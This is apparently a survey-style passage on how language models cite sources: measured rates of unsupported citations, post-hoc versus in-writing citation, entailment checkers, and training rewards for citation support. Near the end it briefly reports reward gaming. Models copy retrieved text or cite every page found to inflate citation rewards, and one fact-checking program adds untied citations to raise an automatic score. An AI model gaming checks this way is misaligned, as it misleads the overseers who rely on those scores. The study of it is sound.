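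In *MagTrace*, Sun and Peng (2026) measured contradiction separately from failure to address the claim. MagTrace is an agent that searches the literature for a material's magnetic order, the pattern in which its atoms' magnetic moments are arranged. Sun and Peng tested it on 18 materials, six times each, and compared it with the same model (Claude Sonnet 5) working from memory or from the abstracts returned by a single search. A smaller model judged whether each cited paper's abstract supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't address it.

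| Evidence available to the model | Citations with an abstract | Contradicted by the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 122 | 21 (17%) |
| Abstracts from one search | 1,274 | 65 (5%) |
| Full agent | 550 | 36 (7%) |

The model working from memory and the single search could both cite anything. For 25% of the magnetic orders that could be checked, none of the titles the model cited from memory led to a paper. In the full agent, software compared each finished answer with the papers the agent had retrieved and would have sent it back once if it cited any others. None of the 108 answers cited a paper outside the retrieved set, but 7% of the abstracts still contradicted the claims citing them.

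The whole failure rate is higher than that 7%, because abstracts that didn't address the claim were more common than contradictory ones. Some of those papers may support the claim in their full text, which the agent could read but the judge could not. The agent's rate of contradiction was slightly higher than the single search's, but the difference is within the uncertainty, so it isn't good evidence that reading more did harm. Working from papers clearly helped compared with relying on memory alone.

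### Citing during or after writing

ALCE provides strong evidence against one way of adding citations after an answer is written. ChatGPT first answered the ASQA questions from memory, and software then attached the most similar of 100 retrieved passages to each sentence. Citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when the model was given five passages and cited them as it wrote. Correctness scores were close, at 38.3 and 40.4 respectively. Gao and colleagues read the answers written from memory and found that many were right but didn't resemble any retrieved passage.

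Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, and recommend adding citations after the text is written for most high-stakes uses. They compared four methods that do this with four that cite during writing, using four sets of questions and claims and nearly always Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two university library staff reviewed 100 outputs for each combination of method and dataset. The sources supported every claim in 78% of the outputs with citations added afterwards, compared with 69% when the model cited as it wrote.

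Only the prompt limited which sources the models could cite. The reviewers found citations that were invented or outside the reference collection in 37% of the outputs with later citations and 41% of the others. These averages include methods with no retrieval, so they don't show how citation timing affects a system that restricts identifiers.

Saxena and colleagues' automatic scores are weaker evidence than the human review. Precision and recall compare citations with a reference list, so a supporting source that isn't on the list counts as an error. The paper also reports "coverage", the share of reference citations that appear in the answer. This is almost the same as its definition of recall, yet one method scored 0.62 for coverage and 0.28 for recall on the same questions. The paper concludes that retrieval is the main driver of citation quality, but on ALCE, the best result among methods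 that add citations after writing the answer came from one without retrieval.

One of FullCite's comparison methods wrote the whole answer first and then searched the supplied documents for matching sentences. On ASQA it beat every FullCite method, scoring 93.74 for documents and 75.07 for passages, but on BioASQ it scored only 47.36 and 16.83. Finding a match afterwards seems to work well when an answer states simple facts and there are only one or two documents to search. It works badly when the source words the fact differently or doesn't contain it.

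None of these experiments varies only when the model adds citations. In ALCE, the model that cited afterwards also wrote without passages, which may explain most of the gap. A fairer test would have a model write from the retrieved passages in both cases and vary only when it adds the citations.

### Kinds of unsupported citation

A failure rate doesn't show how the citations fail, and some failures are much easier to notice than others. The table gives one example of each main kind of failure. The first comes from Jeong's human review and the last from a document that Yeginbergen and colleagues removed from their test. The other three use the blood-pressure example.

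| Kind of failure | Claim | Cited text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong subject | A claim about myeloma, a blood cancer | A paper on environmental chemistry |
| Lost qualification | The drug lowers systolic pressure by 4 mmHg in adults. | The trial enrolled only adults over 60. |
| Two sources merged | The drug lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg and cut strokes by 13%. | S1 gives the 4 mmHg; the 13% comes from pooled trials of many drugs. |
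| Contradiction | The trial recorded fewer strokes. | "The trial did not measure strokes." |
| Topic match only | *Three Billboards Outside Ebbing, Missouri* was filmed in North Carolina. | A summary of the film's plot and cast that gives no filming location |

Limiting citations to retrieved sources should mainly reduce citations on the wrong subject, since a search about myeloma is unlikely to return environmental chemistry. The other four kinds of error can still occur with passages from a good search. Citing a passage that matches the topic but doesn't support the claim is especially likely, because search engines select passages for their relevance to the question, before the model has written the claim.

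The merged sentence about strokes is dangerous because both numbers are accurate and sourced. ALCE's recall measure joins the two passages before judging them, so the entailment model receives both figures and must detect that they describe different treatments. Checking each passage separately would be too strict, because the sentence about enrolment and strokes properly needed two sources. The model therefore has to determine whether the passages together support the whole claim or only contain its parts.

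A reader who sees only the quoted text can spot a contradiction, but not a qualification that the quotation omits, such as "over 60". Citations that drop a qualification may also be counted as "partly supporting" in studies such as Jeong's, which excludes them from the headline error rate.

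## Checking whether the cited passage supports the claim

Before showing the user an answer, a system can compare each claim with the text it cites to check whether the text supports it. Unlike the limit on identifiers, this check depends on judgement, so it can accept a citation that doesn't support the claim or reject one that does.

### The steps of a check

Suppose the model writes, "The drug lowered average systolic blood pressure by 4 mmHg and prevents strokes [S1]." A full check of this sentence has four steps.

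1. Software splits the sentence into two claims, one about blood pressure and one about strokes, so that the good one doesn't fail along with the bad one.
2. It pairs each claim with the cited span and adds the sentences around the span, in case they explain a word like "this" or contain a qualification.
3. An entailment model, or a general language model with suitable instructions, judges whether this text supports the claim.
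4. The system acts on the verdict. It keeps the claim about blood pressure. It can cite another passage for the claim about strokes, rewrite the claim, or remove it.

Since no retrieved passage supports the claim about strokes, the best repair is to rewrite it as "The trial did not measure strokes [S2]."

*CiteFix* (2025) describes a fast way to correct citations while the model is still writing. Software splits the answer at its citation markers and scores every retrieved document against each piece. Some document always scores highest, so a developer also needs to set a minimum score. Otherwise the software may replace one bad citation with another.

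Rewriting takes more work. In *VeriCite* (Qian and Fan, 2025), a language model writes a first answer, and an entailment model checks its claims. The system then extracts useful evidence from each document, and the language model uses that evidence and the first answer to write a final one. This improved citations for five open models on four sets of questions without making the answers less correct. But a rewritten sentence is a new claim, so a cautious system would check it too. A system could also choose its passages before the model writes, which should leave less to repair.

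Some software repairs citations without checking whether the sources support the claims. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a program that writes fact-checking articles for an automatically scored task. If an article mentions a source's filename but never cites the source, the program adds a citation that isn't tied to any particular claim. The paper acknowledges that this raises the score without verifying support.

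### Why a mask can't enforce support

The mask that limits identifiers only has to settle, at each token, whether the text so far can still become an allowed identifier.

The same test would rule out almost nothing if used to check support, because nearly any opening can still become a supported sentence. After "The drug prevents strokes," for example, the model might continue, "according to its maker, but the trial did not measure them [S2]." Whether the source supports the claim can be judged only after the model has written the whole sentence.

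There is also no list of supported sentences to compare a claim with. S1 supports "The average reduction was less than 5 mmHg", though the two share few words, but it doesn't support "The drug lowered systolic blood pressure by 4 mmHg in every patient", which repeats most of S1. Telling these claims apart requires comparing the meaning of the whole claim with that of the whole passage.

A developer could combine the two methods by having an entailment model score every passage once the language model finishes a claim and opens a citation marker. The mask would then allow only the passages that pass, or a "none" label if none does. The language model could not cite a rejected passage, but the entailment model might still accept a passage that doesn't support the claim or reject one that does.

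### citeformer's check

citeformer leaves the question of support to an optional step after the answer is complete. According to citeformer's *Verification*, this step runs three checks.

The existence check looks for source numbers outside the list, and should find none if the grammar worked. The entailment check removes the citation marker from each cited sentence, then runs an entailment model on the sentence and the source text. The citation passes if the model's score is at least 0.5. The documentation's suggested threshold is 0.4 for smaller models, which tend to give lower scores, and 0.7 for journal manuscripts. The coverage check compares each uncited sentence with every source and flags the sentence if any source supports it.

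The library then gives the developer a report with the share of citations that passed. The developer decides what to do about the rest.

The check has documented limits. It tests one sentence at a time, so a claim spread over several sentences can score low even if the source supports it. For example, an answer might read, "The trial enrolled 312 adults over 60. Their average systolic pressure fell by 4 mmHg [1]." The entailment model receives only the second sentence, so it can't link "their" to the adults in the trial. The program that splits the text into sentences can also split it in the wrong place, such as at an unusual abbreviation or a web address.

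citeformer also scores each citation separately, so a sentence that properly draws on two sources would probably fail twice. Human raters in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) answered two questions that avoid this problem. They decided whether the cited sources together supported everything in a sentence, then ticked each source that supported any part of it.

The limit on source length is more serious. The entailment model can process only 512 tokens, roughly a page, and citeformer cuts off the rest of the source. If a paper reports its main result on page 6, the model never receives that result and is likely to reject a correct citation of it.

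Checking claims against shortened evidence can give misleading results. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compared answers from ordinary retrieval with answers from a wiki that a language model had compiled from research papers. The first version of the paper reported support for 40.2% of the wiki's cited claims and 18.9% of those from ordinary retrieval. But the software had shortened the evidence for 128 of the 132 cited claims from ordinary retrieval, and for none of the wiki's. A published correction used the full evidence, and the order reversed. When uncited claims were counted as unsupported, 47.3% of the claims from ordinary retrieval had support, compared with 31.6% of the wiki's.

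The coverage check also misses uncited claims that no source supports. It would flag "The trial enrolled 312 adults over 60" if the model left out the citation to S3, but it would not flag an uncited "The drug prevents strokes", which needs a warning much more.

### What an exact passage saves

When citeformer runs with Claude, it gives the entailment model the exact passage that Claude cited instead of the start of the document. Its documentation calls this a "sharper signal". The model can then check a claim against a cited sentence that appears later in the document, such as on page 6.

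The best argument for returning exact passages is that they make checking much cheaper when the checker charges by the token. Suppose an answer has 20 citations to papers of 6,000 words each. Checking every claim against a whole paper means reading 120,000 words. If the checker reads only a 100-word paragraph around each cited span, it reads 2,000.

Readers save time too. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three science news articles. About 30% were wrong. One group had the full articles, another had the three paragraphs that a search program found most similar to each answer, and a third had a language model's explanation of why the answer was right.

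| What readers saw | Average time for a correct judgement | Accuracy | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The differences in overall accuracy were too small to be reliable, but the groups made different mistakes. Judging from the averages, readers caught about 81% of the wrong answers with the paragraphs, 74% with the full article, and only 40% with the explanation. The explanations were unusually one-sided because the researchers had told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong. The full article seemed to help with answers that drew on several parts of the text, although its advantage over the paragraphs was not statistically significant.

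An interface that shows only a checker's verdict beside a claim could cause the same overconfidence as these explanations. Showing the passage as well should help. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that when people could also see the evidence, explanations did not necessarily make them rely on wrong answers.

But people who check answers faster can still miss errors. In *HoT* (2025), the model highlighted the facts in the question that its answer relied on, which cut the time people took to judge the answer by nearly 25%, to 47 seconds. They correctly judged 84.5% of the right answers but only 54.8% of the wrong ones.

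### Whether readers check citations

Most readers don't open the sources. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to search pages with an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary. The researchers counted clicks on only the first three sources, and they collected the summaries in April, so some summaries may have differed from what people saw. The true rate is probably still very low, though many of these searches may have been too trivial to need checking.

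People seem to check few references even when asked to evaluate accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to use nine AI systems and evaluate the accuracy of their answers. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on 12%. Their satisfaction still averaged above 4 out of 5 for most systems. The study is small, and people can read a reference without hovering over it.

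The students hovered more often than they clicked, which suggests that they preferred evidence they could see without leaving the page. *Show me the evidence* supports this interpretation. It cites earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on source links, while its own participants, who had the evidence in front of them, reported using it. Printing the cited passage beside the claim will probably lead more people to check, but none of these studies compared that design with ordinary links in a chatbot. Many readers will still skip the passage, so the system also needs to do some checking.

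### How well models judge support

The most relevant test of automatic checkers comes from law, where a citation often names a page as well as a case. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and 750 from legal briefs, the written arguments that lawyers submit to courts. Verma assumed that the original citations were good and made bad ones in three ways:

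- An easy error replaced the citation with one from an unrelated document.
- A medium error replaced it with another case cited in the same opinion.
- A hard error kept the case and changed only the page number.

Fourteen model configurations then read the paragraph and the text of the cited page or case, and judged whether the citation supported the point. They caught 93% to 100% of the easy errors and, in the court opinions, 74% to 93% of the medium ones. They caught only 37% to 61% of the citations to the wrong page in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

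The hard errors most resemble those that remain when a system can cite only retrieved sources, because the cited document is still real and on the right subject.

In one example, an opinion cited page 364 of an earlier decision for the principle that courts must read statements in context. Verma changed the page to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its verdict with a quotation that isn't on the page. About two-thirds of the GPT-5 errors that Verma examined included a similar false claim about what the page "expressly states".

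Most of the hard examples contained a quotation attributed to the cited case. In 92% of those that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quoted words were nowhere on the page. An ordinary text search would have caught these errors, so a checker should run one before it asks a model about meaning.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt, telling the models to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a citation just because the topic matched. The table gives the results for four of the models on court opinions.

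| Model | Wrong pages caught | Good citations rejected | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | Good citations rejected, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.5% | 43.7% | 82.6% | 64.2% |

The stricter prompt made every model catch more wrong pages and reject more good citations. GPT-4o-mini caught the most wrong pages but also rejected nearly two-thirds of the good citations. Newer and larger models were not consistently better, although extended reasoning helped GPT-5.4.

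The true catch rates may be somewhat higher, because a changed page sometimes supports the point by chance. Three legal analysts who labelled a sample of the citations agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time. The errors are also artificial, so the rates may differ for mistakes a model makes by itself.

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite weakness. They inserted errors into about 60% of the cited claims in a long report on 25 topics. One edited claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum, while the cited textbook defines it as infinite. Eight judge models caught between 86% and nearly 100% of the edited claims, depending on the kind of error, but they also rejected 18% to 47% of the claims that the cited pages supported.

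The two studies created their bad citations differently, which may explain much of the contrast. Verma kept the claim and changed the cited page, so the claim was usually still true and on topic. Leung and colleagues mostly changed the claim, often making it false, and a judge might flag a false claim from background knowledge without reading the source carefully. A checker for restricted citations has to handle both kinds of error, and a high score on edited claims is weak evidence that it can reject a true claim cited to the wrong passage.

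The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but their scores for factual support were statistically indistinguishable. The study used only one report, and the error rates for good citations are based on about 115 supported claims.

*Structurally-bounded Agentic Graph Exploration for Evidence-Grounded Scholarly DeepSearch* (Hazra, Layek and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-looking figure for its system, Crase, which finds research papers by following citations from one paper to another. Crase extracts a few main claims from each paper and drops a link if the cited paper supports too few of the citing paper's claims. On 50 links, its decisions to keep or drop agreed with the majority of three experts 84.0% of the time.

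That rate describes how experts judged links between whole papers, not claims in AI answers. A kept link counted as correct if it offered "meaningful evidence or topical grounding", so a link could count on topic alone. In Verma's test, the models mistook this kind of match for support. With only 50 links, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The experts were unanimous on 68% of the links, so even a perfect checker would sometimes disagree with one of them.

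### What remains after a check

Suppose a system produces 1,000 cited claims, of which 200 are unsupported, and deletes every claim that a fairly good checker rejects. The checker catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 10% of the 800 supported ones.

The checker removes 160 unsupported claims and misses 40. It also removes 80 supported claims and keeps 720. The user gets 760 claims, 40 of them unsupported. This cuts the error rate from 20% to 5.3%, but a third of the claims the checker removes are supported.

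In general, let u be the share of claims that are unsupported at the start, c the share of those that the checker catches, and r the share of good claims that it rejects. The share of unsupported claims afterwards is:

u(1 − c) / [u(1 − c) + (1 − u)(1 − r)]

The next table applies this formula to three of Verma's results for wrong pages in court opinions. It assumes all 200 bad citations are of that difficult kind, so a system with both easy and hard errors should do better.

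| Checker | Claims left | Unsupported claims left | Good claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 (20.0%) | 0 |
| Invented example | 760 | 40 (5.3%) | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 894 | 127 (14.2%) | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 776 | 80 (10.4%) | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stricter prompt | 553 | 44 (8.0%) | 291 |

The best choice of checker depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A lawyer who will read every flagged citation anyway may want the strict checker, but a system that automatically deletes flagged claims would lose more than a third of its supported claims by using it.

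The starting error rate also matters. If only 50 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the hypothetical checker would catch 40 of them and reject 95 supported claims. The final error rate would be 1.2%, but 70% of the deleted claims would have been supported. As the writing model improves, automatically deleting rejected claims becomes harder to justify than rewriting them, looking for a better passage, or warning the reader.

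Running the same checker again wouldn't catch another 80% of the 40 remaining errors. It would probably miss most of them again, because whatever caused the misses the first time, such as a passage that closely matches the claim's topic, would still be there.

### Training models with rewards for support

A developer can also use the checker during training. A judge model scores the citations in each answer, and the score serves as a reward in reinforcement learning. This should leave fewer errors to catch later, but the model learns to produce citations that the judge scores highly, including those the judge scores highly by mistake.

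In *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of language models, training with one such reward raised the share of claims that the cited text fully supported from about 47% to 65%. Uncited claims fell from 13% to about 1%, and claims with irrelevant citations from 19% to 14%, so the model improved more at adding citations than at avoiding irrelevant ones. These figures come from the same judge whose scores the model was trained to raise, and a separate judge might give lower ones.

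Models may get slightly better at citing passages that support their claims even without a reward for citations. *MCite-RL* (2026) trained models to answer from documents with images. When the reward ignored citations, citation precision rose slightly, then levelled off early. Adding an explicit reward for citations raised it further.

Rewards for support can also make the answers themselves more accurate. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained search agents on questions that require several linked facts. A judge model checked how many of these facts the agent had identified, supported with cited pages, and connected to its answer. The reward was:

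reward = 0.7 × A + 0.3 × A × F

A is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. F is the share of facts that passed, divided by the highest share among the agent's attempts at that question. A correct answer with half the highest share scores 0.85, and a wrong answer scores 0 regardless of its citations.

On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, a 30-billion-parameter agent trained only on correct answers scored 18.9%. The agent trained with the combined reward scored 24.8% and also did better on three other tests. These scores count correct answers, so they don't measure how many citations were supported.

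Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) found less support for citation rewards in *DR Tulu*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter research agent with a changing list of quality criteria and a separate reward for citations. When they split one training run in two and turned off the citation reward in one branch, both branches performed about equally well, so the criteria seem to have produced most of the gains.

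The same study suggests that a judge doesn't have to be very strong. After 1,000 training steps, the agent averaged 59.6 on four benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models writing and applying the criteria, and 58.3 with the much smaller Qwen3-8B doing both. Before reinforcement learning, the average was 53.9. But these scores are for whole reports, and a weak judge could still hurt citations more than it hurts the overall score.

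A model can also earn the reward in ways the developer didn't intend. Shao and colleagues mention that it can copy retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision, and their system can add a criterion that penalises this. An agent could also cite every page it found to raise the chance that one supports the claim. Zhang and colleagues therefore count at most 20 cited pages, and *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) subtracts points for irrelevant citations.

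The judge's instructions sometimes encourage the problem. The prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a fully supported statement as one where "most information" has support and the wording is almost identical to the source. A judge that follows this prompt could rate a copied sentence above an accurate paraphrase. It could also accept "The drug lowered average systolic blood pressure by 4 mmHg in adults of all ages" as supported by S1, because only the last few words are unsupported.

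Leung and colleagues warn that a judge's bias can shape what the model learns, even if the judge's overall score is high. If the judge often rejects good citations, the model may learn to cite less or to hedge its claims. If it often accepts bad ones, the model may learn to produce citations that the judge accepts but that don't support the claim. Two judges with similar scores can have opposite biases, so a developer should measure both kinds of error before using either judge as a reward. The trained model should then be evaluated by people or by a different judge.
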